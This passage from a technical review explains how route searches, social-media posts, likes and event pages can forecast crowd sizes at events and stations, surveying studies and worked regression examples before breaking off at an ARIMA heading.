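Only three of these inputs come from searches, but the two most important inputs were searches in the last hour and the number of users in the last hour. The previous evening's searches were also in the top ten, which suggests that some people plan the night before. The MAE rose when Zhou and colleagues removed the search inputs, but they show this only in a chart and don't give the figures, so the size of the increase is unclear.

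They also report that the forecasts came very close to the actual counts at all six events. This is surprising for New Year's Eve, when the crowd was far larger than on the preceding days. Boosted trees build their forecasts from averages of past outcomes, so they rarely predict far above the highest value in their training data.

The searches and the user counts that measure the crowd both come from Baidu Map, so anything that makes people open the app more often can raise both, even if no more people come. For example, a visitor who looks up a restaurant on the Bund while standing there may add to both counts. Counts of station exits or a phone operator's estimates would provide an independent check.

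In *Deep Sequence Learning with Auxiliary Information for Traffic Prediction*, Liao, McIlwraith and colleagues (2018) used about 114 million searches from the same app, made in Beijing in April and May 2017, to help predict traffic speeds. On 8 April, 3,431 searches pointed to arrivals around the Capital Gym between 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., compared with 417 a week earlier. The excess was clearest for arrivals at 6 p.m., an hour before a concert by the singer Fish Leong. At the Summer Palace, which is usually busy, the May Day holiday only doubled the count, from 3,607 to 7,283.

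Liao and colleagues had to estimate arrival times, so they assumed that people left soon after searching and travelled at a fixed speed, for example 30 km/h by car or 20 km/h by bus. They also dropped searches by anyone more than 2 km from the starting point of the route, because such people seemed less likely to make the trip. This removes idle searches, but also searches by an office worker planning to leave from home that evening. The average estimated journey took 46 minutes, so the typical warning was under an hour.

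A public search index can give similar advance warning without route data. *Predicting Road Conditions with Internet Search* (Askitas, 2016) compared hourly Google searches for "Stau", the German word for traffic jam, with the number of jams that volunteers reported to the motoring club ADAC. Over about seven weeks in 2015, searches peaked at 7 a.m. and 4 p.m., and jam reports peaked two hours later. People mostly search before they drive, and many include the number of the motorway they plan to use.

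In a test with ten repetitions, Askitas fitted two models on data up to the search peak and forecast the jams two hours later. One model used the hour, the weekday and past jam reports. The other replaced the past jam reports with searches from two hours earlier, and its root mean squared error was 36% lower in the morning and 23% lower in the afternoon. Askitas did not test a model with both, so the gain from adding searches to past jam reports is unknown. Some drivers presumably search because they have heard about a jam on the radio, so their searches come after the first reports of it. The lead of searches over jams may also have shrunk since 2015. Askitas expected this to happen once drivers could search by voice or see live traffic on their phones.

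### Forecasts a week ahead from transit searches

To predict crowds further ahead, forecasters need searches in which people enter a future date. In *CityProphet*, Konishi, Maruyama and colleagues (2016) used more than 370 million queries from a Japanese transit app to predict crowded events a week in advance. They observed that searches for a given date usually build up in a similar pattern as the date approaches, so early searches can be used to estimate the final total, even for an event that has never happened before.

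Tsubouchi, Shimosaka and colleagues (2017), in *Irregular Congestion Prediction, not Detection*, describe the method in detail. It makes two forecasts of how many searches people will make on the day itself for a given station and hour. The first is a weighted sum of the searches already made for that time and the hours around it, with weights learned from earlier dates. The second is the usual number for such a day, based on things like the weekday and the weather. The method then compares the two:

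score = |forecast from early searches − usual number| ÷ usual number

If the forecast from early searches for Saturday at 6 p.m. is 800 searches on the day, and a normal Saturday has 100, the score is 7. For a normal Saturday, both forecasts are near 100, so the score is near zero.

Tsubouchi and colleagues tested this method at 103 stations, using about 100 million searches from November 2015 to January 2016. For each alarm, three people searched the web and Twitter for a matching event. They found one for about 80% of alarms scoring at least 7, but for only about 60% of those scoring at least 5. The method therefore works for a huge comics fair but is unreliable for mid-sized events. They checked only the alarms, so the test does not show how many crowds the method missed.

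CityProphet also forecast searches rather than visitors. In the 2020 report that contains the Shibuya example, Anno and his colleagues compared CityProphet's crowding scores with the numbers of phones that a disaster-alert app recorded near the stations and venues. At Shibuya, the score was off by an average of 32 times the usual crowd.

Their own model, CityGuardian, learns from past dates how far a rise in searches goes with a rise in recorded phones. At Shibuya the average error in the score fell to 0.70, and Anno and colleagues report an average improvement of 89.8% across the places they tested. Most of that reflects how badly CityProphet did. At Ajinomoto Stadium in Tokyo, they also included a model without any searches, which used the weather, the weekday and the time of day:

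| Model | MAE at the stadium, in recorded phones |
|---|---|
| Calendar and weather only | 28.0 |
| CityProphet | 166 |
| CityGuardian | 25.0 |

CityGuardian beat the model without searches by about 11%, but this difference was smaller than the spread of its results across test runs (±4.45). Its advantage was proportionally larger in hours with at least four times the usual crowd, where the error measure fell from 1.45 to 0.64, though these results also varied widely. A stadium is quiet most of the time, and those hours can be forecast well enough from a calendar.

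A week before the stadium hosted the third-place match of the Rugby World Cup on 1 November 2019, CityGuardian forecast the peak around the 6 p.m. kick-off fairly well, while the calendar model missed it. But CityGuardian's forecast for the hours after 6 p.m. was too low, probably because so many spectators had entered the kick-off as their arrival time. Searches by arrival time measure how many people are arriving, but safety depends on how many are present. If 5,000 people arrive by 5 p.m. and another 20,000 by 6 p.m., and none leave, the stadium holds 25,000 at 7 p.m. even if nobody searched for that hour. Adding up arrivals and subtracting estimated departures would correct this.

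The same team published *Supervised-CityProphet* (Anno, Tsubouchi and Shimosaka, 2020), which turned CityProphet into a regression that learns from actual visitor numbers. In their tests, it predicted unusual crowds a week ahead more accurately than the comparison models.

Rare events were still hard to forecast. If one hour in a thousand is exceptionally crowded, a regression can achieve a low average error by fitting the other 999 and underestimating the crowd in that one. CityOutlook, the team's next model, gave crowded hours more weight. This reduced the bias towards ordinary days, but the model's learned parameters then depended heavily on a handful of events and could change a lot if one of them was unusual.

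Anno, Tsubouchi and Shimosaka (2023), in *CityOutlook+*, addressed this instability by creating artificial examples of crowded hours, a technique that CityGuardian had also used. In its basic form, the technique picks a point between two similar real examples. If one crowded hour had 40 early searches and a score of 4, and another had 60 and a score of 6, an artificial hour halfway between them has 50 searches and a score of 5. CityOutlook+ forecast better than CityOutlook on real data. But the artificial hours contain no new events, so examples made from two rugby matches don't show how people search before a fireworks display.

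### Venues far from a station

Users of transit apps mostly search for stations, but many events take place elsewhere. People going to a riverbank fireworks display, for example, may get off the train at any of several stations and walk. *Early crowd forecasting away from stations by geographically complemented regression* (Anno, Tsubouchi and Shimosaka, 2025) extends the forecasts to places away from stations. Its model uses searches made more than a week before the event, the day of the week and the time. It also learns from phone location data where people go after they arrive at each nearby station.

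As a simplified example, suppose the searches point to 10,000 arrivals at one station and 4,000 at another. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second usually walk to the river, the forecast is 5,000 people there. The real model learns the patterns of several stations together, so it can use data from one station in forecasts for others with similar surroundings.

Anno and colleagues tested the method on 12 large events in Japan in 2019 and 2020, including the Jingu Gaien fireworks in Tokyo, Comic Market 96 and the Rugby World Cup. Its forecasts a week ahead were, at best, 42% better than those of CityOutlook+. Because CityOutlook+ also uses transit searches, this figure measures the benefit of following people beyond the station. It does not show how much worse a forecast without any searches would have been.

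Rural events may draw most of their visitors by car. In *Origin-Destination Extraction from Large-Scale Route Search Records for Tourism Trend Analysis*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 380 million searches on the route and toll service of NEXCO East, a Japanese expressway operator. They counted the daily searches between every pair of the network's 2,728 interchanges, separating searches that specified a future time from the rest. Searches for interchanges near Hitachi Seaside Park, famous for its blue nemophila flowers, rose on the weekends before the Golden Week holidays in spring, perhaps because visitors wanted to avoid the holiday traffic.

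A calendar that marks only Golden Week would miss this shift. However, Ge and colleagues compared the searches with the known seasons for flowers, autumn leaves and skiing, not with traffic or visitor counts, so they did not measure any gain in accuracy. An interchange also serves a whole area, so a driver who looks up the exit nearest to a fair may be visiting relatives.

### Published forecasts and access to the logs

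In 2018, Yahoo! JAPAN turned the CityProphet research into a service for passengers. Its transit app showed expected crowding on 26 lines in the Tokyo area for five days, including the current one, according to the company's *Irregular Congestion Forecast* announcement (2018). The company hoped that users would leave earlier or take another line. If enough of them do, fewer people turn up than forecast, and the forecast looks wrong because users acted on it. A model later trained on those days may also underestimate how many people each search would bring without a warning.

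The forecasts did not show why a crowd would form, so the app displayed Twitter posts about the line. In *Why does the station get crowded irregularly in the near future?*, Yamashita, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2018) analysed posts about future events to find the cause automatically. The cause affects what a station should prepare for, since a concert audience leaves all at once while visitors to a fair leave over several hours. Yahoo! JAPAN's *Station Congestion Prediction* announcement (2020) describes a live version, which compares the day's searches with the usual number every ten minutes and checks for posts about stations restricting entry.

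Outsiders can rarely repeat this research, because the app companies and road operators own the logs. Zhou and colleagues worked for Baidu, and the Japanese transit studies had authors from Yahoo! JAPAN. NEXCO East supplied its data through a joint project with the University of Tokyo, which also produced *FRTP* (2024), a study of long-term traffic prediction. The Beijing data that Liao and colleagues released are an exception, but they cover only two months of 2017.

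An organiser or transport operator therefore usually needs a partnership. Seibu Railway and Yahoo! JAPAN's *Trial of Railway Congestion Forecasts* announcement (2019) describes a 33-day trial in which the partners combined route searches with the railway's counts of passengers leaving each station, and published forecasts for five stations. One of these serves a baseball stadium, where they hoped to persuade fans to arrive early. The trial was a test for a commercial data service that Yahoo! JAPAN planned to offer to companies and local authorities. A partnership like this also provides the passenger counts that a model needs to estimate the number of people from searches.

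Privacy rules limit what a company can share. Yahoo! JAPAN collected its users' location and search data with their consent, and the researchers received records without names or other identifying details. Zhou and colleagues argue that their method raises no privacy issue because it uses only totals. This is largely true for a promenade with thousands of searches an hour, but a total of one search from a small village to a clinic could reveal who made it. Individual records carry a greater risk. Liao and colleagues describe records that include an anonymised user number, the time and the user's coordinates. A series of searches from the same address at night could show where that user lives.

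Crowd forecasts don't require individual records. A method like CityProphet needs only the number of searches for each destination and arrival time, grouped by how many days ahead people searched. A company can protect users further by withholding small numbers, but this removes the earliest signs of small events. If it hides every count below 10, a village fair that has 8 searches for each of six arrival hours a week before it opens will appear to have none. Releasing one total for the whole day would show all 48 searches, but not when the visitors plan to arrive.

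## Social-media posts, likes and event pages

Outsiders can rarely get route-search logs, but many social-media posts are public, and their like counts are usually visible. People use these platforms at every stage of a visit, from liking a poster weeks ahead to posting a photo from the gate, and each kind of activity helps predict crowd size at a different lead time.

| Signal | What it mostly reflects | Useful horizon |
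|---|---|---|
| Posts sent from near the venue | People who have arrived or are close by | About an hour |
| Posts that announce an event on a future date | Publicity and personal plans | Days |
| Likes and saves on promotional posts | Interest in going, or only in the performer | Days to weeks |
| Clicks on "going" or "interested" on an event page | Stated plans to attend | Days to weeks |

A click on "going" comes closest to a stated plan, but clicking is easy and doesn't commit anyone to attend, so forecasters have to calibrate clicks against past attendance. Suppose three earlier street fairs drew 1.5, 2 and 2.5 visitors per click, because most visitors never opened the page. For a new fair with 4,000 clicks, the average ratio would give a forecast of 8,000 visitors, and the lowest and highest ratios would give a range of 6,000 to 10,000.

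In a 2014 study included in the review by Wang and colleagues, Du and colleagues predicted which members of Douban, a Chinese social network with event listings, would attend events. They based their predictions on members' interests and gave older interests less weight. Estimating a crowd is a different task because crowds also include people who have never used the site.

### Matching posts to an event

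Place and time may be enough to link a post sent from a venue to an event. *Mining Transportation Information from Social Media for Planned and Unplanned Events* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2016) describes how engineers in Buffalo collected tweets around Mets–Willets Point, a New York subway station serving a baseball stadium and the US Open tennis centre. They drew a box around the station and both venues, and kept only tweets with coordinates inside it.

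Some tweets in such a box are unrelated to an event, so the engineers listed the hashtags in each four-hour period and looked for peaks. They also counted tweets that contained the same words without the # sign. This method identified about 88% of 65 days with a Mets home game, and about 98% of the days it flagged as game days did have a game. It also detected a Cirque du Soleil show from only 34 hashtag matches.

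Hashtags can be misleading, as *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) shows with tweets about Dutch football matches and concerts. The tag for Ajax's home match against Twente is #ajatwe, but some people write #tweaja. A program that took the reversed tag literally would assign the post to the return match in another city. People also use #beyonce in posts that have nothing to do with a Beyoncé concert.

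Few posts come from the venue days before an event. A forecaster can instead look for posts that name both the venue and a future date, as one study of Tokyo venues did, or compare each post's meaning with a description of the event. Wang and colleagues took the second approach with Rednote, a Chinese platform also known as Xiaohongshu. For each event, they searched by keyword and collected up to 100 of the most-liked posts. They then gave the language model GPT-4 the event's title, type and summary along with each post's text, hashtags and location tag, and asked whether the post was related to the event.

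Human judgments of the posts for 5% of the events in each category matched the model's answers about 90% of the time. Most disagreements concerned posts that recommended several events or discussed the result of a match. A 10% error rate has little effect if the errors fall on posts with few likes, but a single viral post matched to the wrong event can have more likes than 99 other posts combined.

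Language models can also write the search queries. *SeMob* (2025) uses one to generate five Twitter queries for each event, based on the event's name, nicknames and likely hashtags. After a program removes duplicates, the model filters out irrelevant tweets and describes the level of attention in words such as "widely discussed" or "moderate attention". These labels are harder to calibrate than counts, since "widely discussed" could describe 5,000 posts about a book fair or 500,000 about a pop star.

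### From posts to a number

After finding the right posts, forecasters have to decide what to count. Automated accounts can publish the same announcement hundreds of times, so researchers usually remove identical texts. In a separate study of road traffic in Virginia, the Buffalo group also removed accounts run by traffic authorities and some run by news media, because it wanted to measure the public's activity. Duplicate event listings also have to be merged, or one concert listed on three websites would count as three. In *Why so many people?*, Pereira, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) merged listings for the same day and place if their names were more than about 85% similar.

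Deciding whether to remove retweets is harder, because a retweet adds no new text but the person who sends it may be interested in going. Removing retweets also leaves less data for small events, and in the Dutch study three of 35 concerts fell below the minimum of 15 tweets.

Counting users instead of posts avoids treating a fan who posts 20 times as 20 people. During events, the number of passengers at Mets–Willets Point had a correlation of 0.70 with the number of Twitter users and 0.63 with the number of tweets. Counting users takes little extra work because each tweet comes with a username.

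Like counts also have to be adjusted because a few posts receive most of the likes. Pereira and colleagues doubt that demand rises in proportion to popularity, since an artist with millions of likes may not attract a thousand times as many people as one with thousands. A common solution is to use the logarithm of the count in a regression, so that an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 likes adds the same number of predicted visitors as an increase from 10,000 to 100,000.

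The result also depends on whether the forecaster adds up the likes before or after taking logarithms. Suppose two events each have 100 posts and 10,000 likes. The first has 100 likes on every post, while the second has 9,901 on one post and one on each of the others. If the forecaster adds up the likes first, both events get the same score. If the forecaster instead takes log₁₀(1 + likes) for each post and then adds, the first event scores about 200 and the second about 34. Taking logarithms first is better if the viral post is a joke that has little to do with attendance, but worse if it is the organiser's main announcement.

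Like counts also change after the event. A platform normally shows only the current total, so someone who collects the data a month after a concert cannot tell how many likes a post had a week before it. Wang and colleagues exclude posts from more than two months before an event, which keeps out posts about last year's edition, but they assign likes by the date of the post, so likes added to a promotional post after the event would still count as promotion. To test a forecast fairly, researchers have to save the counts at the information cut-off.

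### Tweets and subway passengers

The Buffalo engineers, Ming Ni, Qing He and Jing Gao, compared these tweets with turnstile counts from April to October 2014 to see whether tweets could improve forecasts of the number of passengers entering and leaving the station during events. A regression on the numbers of tweets and users had an adjusted R-squared of 0.62, compared with 0.40 for a seasonal time-series model that used only past passenger numbers. Using both kinds of data raised it to 0.70. The regression's average percentage error was a third lower than the time-series model's, and a more complex combination of models cut the error by over 40%.

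In practice, the gains would probably be smaller. The turnstile data came in four-hour totals, so the engineers added up tweets over four hours and shifted that window one hour earlier. To predict passengers from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m., they would use tweets from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. Three of those four hours fall inside the period being predicted, and by 8 p.m. most spectators for a 7:10 p.m. game have arrived. With a two-hour shift, the R-squared fell to 0.51, and half of the window still overlapped. Forecasting the full period before it starts requires a shift of at least four hours, for which they report no R-squared.

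The time-series model also included no information about the events. The engineers assumed that transport operators lack a complete schedule, which is reasonable for concerts and speeches but not for baseball, where the league publishes its fixtures months ahead. Including whether there was a game would help a lot, because the station's busiest four-hour period averaged about 8,100 passengers on event days and 2,200 on other days. The engineers also divided the periods at random into training and test data, so a model could be trained on games in September and tested on one in May. In its announcement, the University at Buffalo (2017) called the study preliminary.

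Xue and co-authors (2022) did something similar with posts on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they selected posts by location tag and time, then used the count to forecast the number of subway passengers in the following hour.

### Likes in Singapore and Austria

Promotion starts weeks before an event, so likes can give earlier warning. Pereira and colleagues used Facebook likes to explain unusual crowds on public transport in three parts of Singapore: a stadium district, the Expo exhibition centre and the Esplanade waterfront. From four months of smartcard data, they picked out periods in which arrivals exceeded the 90th percentile, and measured each crowd as the number of arrivals above the median. They then modelled it as a sum:

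crowd = unexplained part + contribution of event 1 + … + contribution of event k

Each event's contribution depends on features such as its category, the topics in its description, the day of the week, its Facebook likes and the number of Google results for its title. The smartcard data show only total arrivals, so the model learns the contributions by comparing days with different combinations of events. On Christmas Eve 2012, for example, it attributed 2,159 of the extra arrivals at the Expo between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m. to an electronics fair and 1,326 to a fair for Malay food and lifestyle products, and left 1,032 unexplained. The split is plausible but can't be checked, because nobody counted how many visitors to each fair came by public transport.

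Pereira and colleagues also predicted the size of crowds that they had held back from the model:

| Area | Average crowd | MAE | Correlation with actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 383 | 272 | 0.68 |
| Expo | 2,837 | 2,003 | 0.84 |
| Esplanade | 232 | 193 | 0.41 |

The model distinguished large crowds from small ones at the Expo, but its typical error was about 70% of the average crowd. It performed worst at the Esplanade, which had 17 events on an average day, many of them small. Pereira and colleagues designed the model to explain past crowds, and they list what a forecasting version would need, including seasonal patterns and ordinary demand. They did not run it without likes, so the results do not show how much likes contributed. In an earlier study of an isolated venue with one event at a time, the same group found that simple online information, including the type of event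 and whether it or its performer had a Wikipedia page, cut the root mean squared error by more than half.

*Exploring the predictive ability of LIKES of posts on the Facebook pages* (Gunter, Önder and Gindl, 2019) compared forecasts of monthly arrivals in four Austrian cities, Graz, Innsbruck, Salzburg and Vienna, with and without likes on the tourist boards' pages. Some models used monthly totals of likes, while others used daily figures and estimated a separate weight for each day. The benchmarks used only past arrivals. The table compares one-month-ahead forecasts from the best model of each kind, based on the detailed results that Gunter and colleagues presented in 2020.

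| City | MAE, past arrivals only | MAE, best model with likes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 1,740 | 1,949 | 12% higher |
| Innsbruck | 2,164 | 2,285 | 6% higher |
| Salzburg | 3,553 | 3,467 | 2% lower |
| Vienna | 10,404 | 10,291 | 1% lower |

The best models in Salzburg and Vienna also used Google Trends. One month ahead, no model that used likes without Google Trends had a lower MAE than the best benchmark in any of the four cities. The gains in Vienna grew to about 8% at two and three months. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because a forecaster has to choose a model before knowing which will be most accurate. In a companion paper, *Utilizing Facebook Statistics in Tourism Demand Modeling and Destination Marketing* (2019), the same three researchers concluded that likes were already a useful leading indicator, "albeit not the only one".

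Likes on an event's own posts could predict attendance better, because the event has a date. Someone who likes a photo of Vienna in the snow may visit in three years or never, but a fan who likes the announcement of a Saturday concert can only go that day. However, the Austrian results and the small contribution of social media at Mount Longhu are reasons for caution.

### Who posts and who comes

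Many people who post about an event never attend it, including fans who live too far away or could not get a ticket. In *Exploring social media for event attendance*, Monteiro de Lira, Perego and Renso (2017) tried to distinguish attendees from other people who posted about two British music festivals, Creamfields and the V Festival. Their classifiers used a post's text, timing, images and the author's social connections, but no location tags. At best, they identified future visitors to Creamfields with about 87% accuracy. A follow-up by Monteiro de Lira, Macdonald and colleagues reached about 91% and examined how well a classifier trained on one event worked for another.

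*Predicting event attendance exploring social influence* (2020) reused the tweets. Only 44% to 46% of those posted before the festivals came from people who attended. Always predicting "won't attend" would be right about 55% of the time, so 87% accuracy is a considerable improvement.

High accuracy for individuals does not guarantee a good total. Suppose that 10,000 people post about a festival and 4,500 of them will come. A classifier that is right 87% of the time for both groups recognises 3,915 of these visitors and wrongly adds 715 others. It counts 4,630, which is close because the errors nearly cancel out. The next year, a more famous headliner draws posts from fans abroad, and only 2,000 of the 10,000 will come. The classifier now counts 1,740 visitors and 1,040 others, or 2,780, which is 39% too many. If the error rates are known and stable, a forecaster can correct for this:

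share who will come = (share counted − f) ÷ (h − f)

Here h is the share of visitors the classifier correctly labels as visitors, and f is the share of other people it wrongly labels as visitors. In the second year, (0.278 − 0.13) ÷ (0.87 − 0.13) gives 0.2, the correct share. The forecaster still has to estimate how many visitors never post.

The number of visitors per like depends on the audience, since a platform's users don't represent everyone who attends events. A pop concert may bring 20 visitors per 1,000 likes and a flower show 200, because many people who enjoy flower shows don't use the platform. A single ratio for both would overestimate attendance at the concert and underestimate it at the flower show. Wang and colleagues allow for such differences by measuring popularity separately for concerts, exhibitions, sports and fireworks. They found that the relation between popularity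 and arrivals varied by type of event, and was weaker for visitors who came by air than for those who took the metro or high-speed rail.

Calibrating by type works only if events of the same type have similar audiences. The usual ratio of online activity to attendance may not hold for a concert by a singer with millions of fans overseas, though a forecaster can at least cap the forecast at the hall's capacity.

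Organisers can also buy attention. Advertising can bring both likes and visitors, so its effect on the forecast depends on whether likes gained this way bring as many visitors as unpaid ones. Likes from fake accounts bring no visitors. If 2,000 of a festival's 10,000 likes are fake, a model trained on genuine likes that assumes a fixed ratio of visitors to likes will forecast 25% too many visitors. The error is smaller when the share of fake likes is steady from event to event, because the model learns a lower ratio from past events. Counting saves, comments and distinct commenters separately may reveal a sudden purchase of likes, although sellers can fake those too.

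### Access to platform data

Much of the research on tweets depends on data that are no longer available on the same terms. In 2019 Twitter stopped letting users attach precise coordinates to ordinary tweets. Tsukada, Zhan and colleagues point out in *Crowd Forecasting at Venues with Microblog Posts Referring to Future Events* that this ended an approach that relied on posts created inside a target area. The Buffalo method needs such posts to count tweets around a stadium, but a forecaster could still search for hashtags and venue names.

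In 2023 Twitter, soon renamed X, also ended free access to posts through its programming interface, including a generous programme for academics. It began charging $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month for a million. Ten thousand posts a month would be enough to follow a few local festivals, but the Buffalo group had collected 29.7 million geotagged tweets from New York in 2014.

Facebook tightened its rules on data access earlier. Gunter and colleagues had collected likes through its programming interface with software they wrote. In 2018 the company stopped giving apps the guest lists of events, and in 2024 its owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track public posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions, so most festival organisers and transport companies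 cannot use it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators have also been able to request some non-public data. The law grants both kinds of access only for research on systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. A study of deadly crowding might qualify, but a routine attendance forecast for a festival probably wouldn't.

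Many researchers therefore collect posts directly from the websites. Wang and colleagues did this on Rednote, and Yu (2025) did it on Weibo for *Sentiment Analysis-Based Subway Passenger Flow Prediction and Decision Support*. This can work for a single study, but an operator that needs a forecast every morning could lose the data if the platform redesigns its pages, requires a login or blocks the program that collects the posts. A platform's terms may also forbid automated collection. Pereira and colleagues collected data from event websites only where the terms allowed it.

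Old data also disappear. The original festival dataset had 460 labelled tweets from before each event, but the researchers who reused it could recover only 320 for the V Festival and 330 for Creamfields, because users had deleted their accounts. The statistics for organisers' own pages are more dependable, and organisers can save them daily and compare them with attendance at their earlier events. However, they cannot see the same statistics for a rival event on the same evening.

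## Adding attention to regression and time-series models

Regression is the simplest way to turn daily counts of searches or likes into a forecast of visitor numbers. It estimates from past data how many more people come when attention is higher, after accounting for the calendar, the weather and past attendance. Before fitting a model, forecasters need to determine which of these counts they will have when they make the forecast.

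### Lags and the information cut-off

For a forecast made h days before an event, the newest usable attention data are from h days before the event, or earlier if the data arrive late. Google's new interface has a two-day delay, so the newest searches available for a forecast made seven days ahead are from nine days before the event.

The same rule applies to every other input. *Forecasting Visitor Demand from Open AI-Camera Counts and Weather* (Khanzada, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) forecasts daily counts at three tourist sites in Fukui, Japan, one to seven days ahead, without an attention signal. Its model received the latest count available at the cut-off, the count from the same weekday a week before the target day, and the average of the latest 28 days. The model was trained on observed weather but tested with the weather forecasts available at the time.

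At a mountain park, adding the weather forecast cut the error of predictions made three days ahead from 38.5% to 31.9% of all vehicles counted. This was 94% of the gain that perfect knowledge of the weather would have given. Six days ahead, the forecast gave only 23% of that gain, a drop that testing with observed weather would not have shown.

A forecast is *ex ante* if it uses only what was known in advance, and *ex post* if it uses later values of the predictors (*Forecasting with regression*). Ex post results can make an attention signal look far more useful than it is. In *Behind the Content*, Eustache and Favier (2026) compared daily entries at six cultural attractions in Orléans, France, with mobile views of their Wikipedia pages. A 1% rise in views was associated with about 0.14% more visitors on the same day, but only 0.02% more on the next day. They attribute the difference to people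 looking up an attraction while they are there. Adding earlier views to a calendar model lowered its root mean squared error by only 1.1% over the last 180 days, and by 1.7% in a month-by-month test.

For a forecast h days ahead, the most direct way to respect the cut-off is to use only lags of h days or more. This requires a separate model for each horizon, since searches from the day before the event are available to a one-day-ahead forecast but not to a week-ahead one.

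A forecaster can also predict the attention signal and then use it to estimate visitor numbers. *Google Trends data and transfer function models to predict tourism demand* does this for American tourists in Italy. The method adds a source of error, and if the predicted searches depend only on past searches, it adds no information beyond those past searches. It makes most sense when searches follow a regular pattern, such as always doubling in the last three days before the event.

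For annual events it is often easier to compare editions at the same number of days before opening. The figures below are invented.

| Edition | Page views, 28 days before | 14 days before | 7 days before | Opening day | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 3,000 | 8,000 | 13,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
| Two years ago | 4,000 | 10,000 | 17,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Last year | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 29,000 | 42,000 |
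| This year | 5,000 | 11,000 | – | – | ? |

View counts are cumulative. The three past editions drew 4, 4.5 and 3.5 visitors for each view recorded by 14 days before opening. The average ratio gives a forecast of 44,000 visitors this year, and the lowest and highest ratios give a range of 38,500 to 49,500. The same calculation 28 days before opening would have given a wider range, from 35,000 to about 56,000. Last year's early view count was unusually high, perhaps because the organiser announced the line-up sooner, and such differences matter less as opening day approaches.

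Comparing editions by calendar date would be misleading if the festival's dates had changed. If it opened on 10 August last year and opens on 17 August this year, 3 August is seven days before last year's opening but 14 days before this year's. This year's 11,000 views would look like a sharp drop from 18,000, when the correct comparison is with last year's figure 14 days before opening, which was 12,000.

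### The regression, term by term

If attendance on many past days is available, a regression can use all of it at once. A typical model for a horizon of up to seven days is:

ln y(t) = a + b · ln y(t−7) + c · calendar(t) + d · weather(t) + g · ln s(t−h) + e(t)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is a constant, and the other letters have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning | Known h days ahead? |
|---|---|---|
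| y(t−7) | Attendance on the same weekday a week earlier | Yes, if h is at most 7 |
| calendar(t) | Weekday, holidays, school terms, other events | Yes |
| weather(t) | Rain, wind, sunshine, temperature | Only as a forecast |
| s(t−h) | The attention signal h days earlier | Yes, unless the data arrive late |
| e(t) | Everything the model leaves out | No |

For a one-day horizon, yesterday's attendance is also worth adding, because Yang and colleagues found a strong link between attendance on consecutive days at the Osaka expo. For horizons beyond a week, y(t−14) can replace y(t−7).

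Taking the logarithm of attendance lets the model treat effects as percentage changes, which suits events of different sizes. A rainy day might keep 10,000 visitors away from a large fair and 500 from a small one, but the same percentage of each. The percentage can still vary with the type of venue. Khanzada and colleagues found that 10 mm of rain was associated with 3% fewer people at a railway station, 9% fewer at a coastal cliff and 37% fewer vehicles at the mountain park. A weather coefficient estimated for an indoor trade fair is therefore of little use for predicting attendance at a fireworks display.

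Most of a model's accuracy often comes from the calendar. At the station, a model with the calendar and past counts had an error of 11.9% one day ahead, compared with 19.3% for repeating last week's count. Searches also rise before weekends and holidays, so the model already includes part of the information they could provide. The coefficient g measures only what searches add beyond that, for instance when they are higher than usual before a Saturday.

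The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so researchers usually add 1 to every count before taking logs, as both the Fukui and Orléans teams did. This makes almost no difference to a count of 20,000, but it distorts small ones. The Orléans attractions had a median of only three mobile page views a day, and a doubling from three to six enters the model as a rise from four to seven, or 75%.

The forecaster also has to choose how many lags of the signal to include. OTexts' *Lagged predictors*, part of an online textbook, shows a standard method using monthly figures for an insurer and its advertising. It compares four models by the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which combines a measure of poor fit with a penalty for each extra coefficient. The AICc was 68.5 with only the current month's advertising, 60.0 with the previous month added, and 62.8 and 65.5 with still older months. The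 two-month model was best because it had the lowest score. All four models used the same months of data so that their scores were comparable. For a crowd forecast, the candidates would start at a lag of h days.

### What an elasticity means, and how uncertain it is

The coefficient g is an *elasticity*, roughly the percentage change in attendance that goes with a 1% change in the signal. If searches are r times as high as usual, the model multiplies its forecast by r to the power g.

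In an invented example, a festival's baseline forecast is 40,000 visitors, and searches are twice their usual level:

| Elasticity | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 · 2^0.1 | about 42,900 |
| 0.3 | 40,000 · 2^0.3 | about 49,200 |
| 0.5 | 40,000 · 2^0.5 | about 56,600 |

The organiser would probably hire different numbers of stewards for 43,000 and 57,000 people, so the elasticity matters, and a handful of past events cannot pin it down. In a regression on searches alone, its standard error is approximately

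SE(g) = σ ÷ (v · √(n − 1))

where n is the number of past events, σ is the typical error of the model in logarithms, and v is the standard deviation of log searches between events. If σ is 0.15 (misses of about 15%), v is 0.4 and there are five past events, the standard error is about 0.19. With so little data, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors each way. An estimate of 0.3 could then mean anything from −0.3 to 0.9, and the forecast could be anywhere from 32,500 to 74,600. With 50 comparable events, the interval shrinks to about 0.19 to 0.41, or 45,600 to 53,100 visitors. The usual miss of about 15% comes on top of that.

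Adding data from more past editions does not help much if searches barely changed between them, because v is then small. If searches never rose more than 20% above normal, the data provide no evidence of how a doubling in searches would affect crowd size.

Measured elasticities can be low. Eustache and Favier estimated 0.13 for the attractions in Orléans, with about 0.06 for the less visited ones and 0.21 for the busier ones. At 0.13, doubling the signal would raise a forecast of 40,000 to only 43,800. Because these are same-day estimates, they are too high for a forecast made the day before. The elasticity could be higher for a festival, since people search for it in advance, but organisers can't assume this.

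With few past events, it is safer to pull the elasticity towards the value for similar events, or towards zero, and to publish a range. Khanzada and colleagues used a related idea for newly installed cameras. With three days of data, a regression for the next day's hourly counts did 9 to 14 percentage points worse than copying the count from the same hour last week. They then took a weighted average of the two forecasts' logarithms, giving the regression a weight of n ÷ 56 after n days and last week's count the rest. This combined forecast beat the copied counts after only three days. A six-month exposition could start the same way, giving the search-based model a weight of one eighth after the first week.

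### ARIMA with outside predictors

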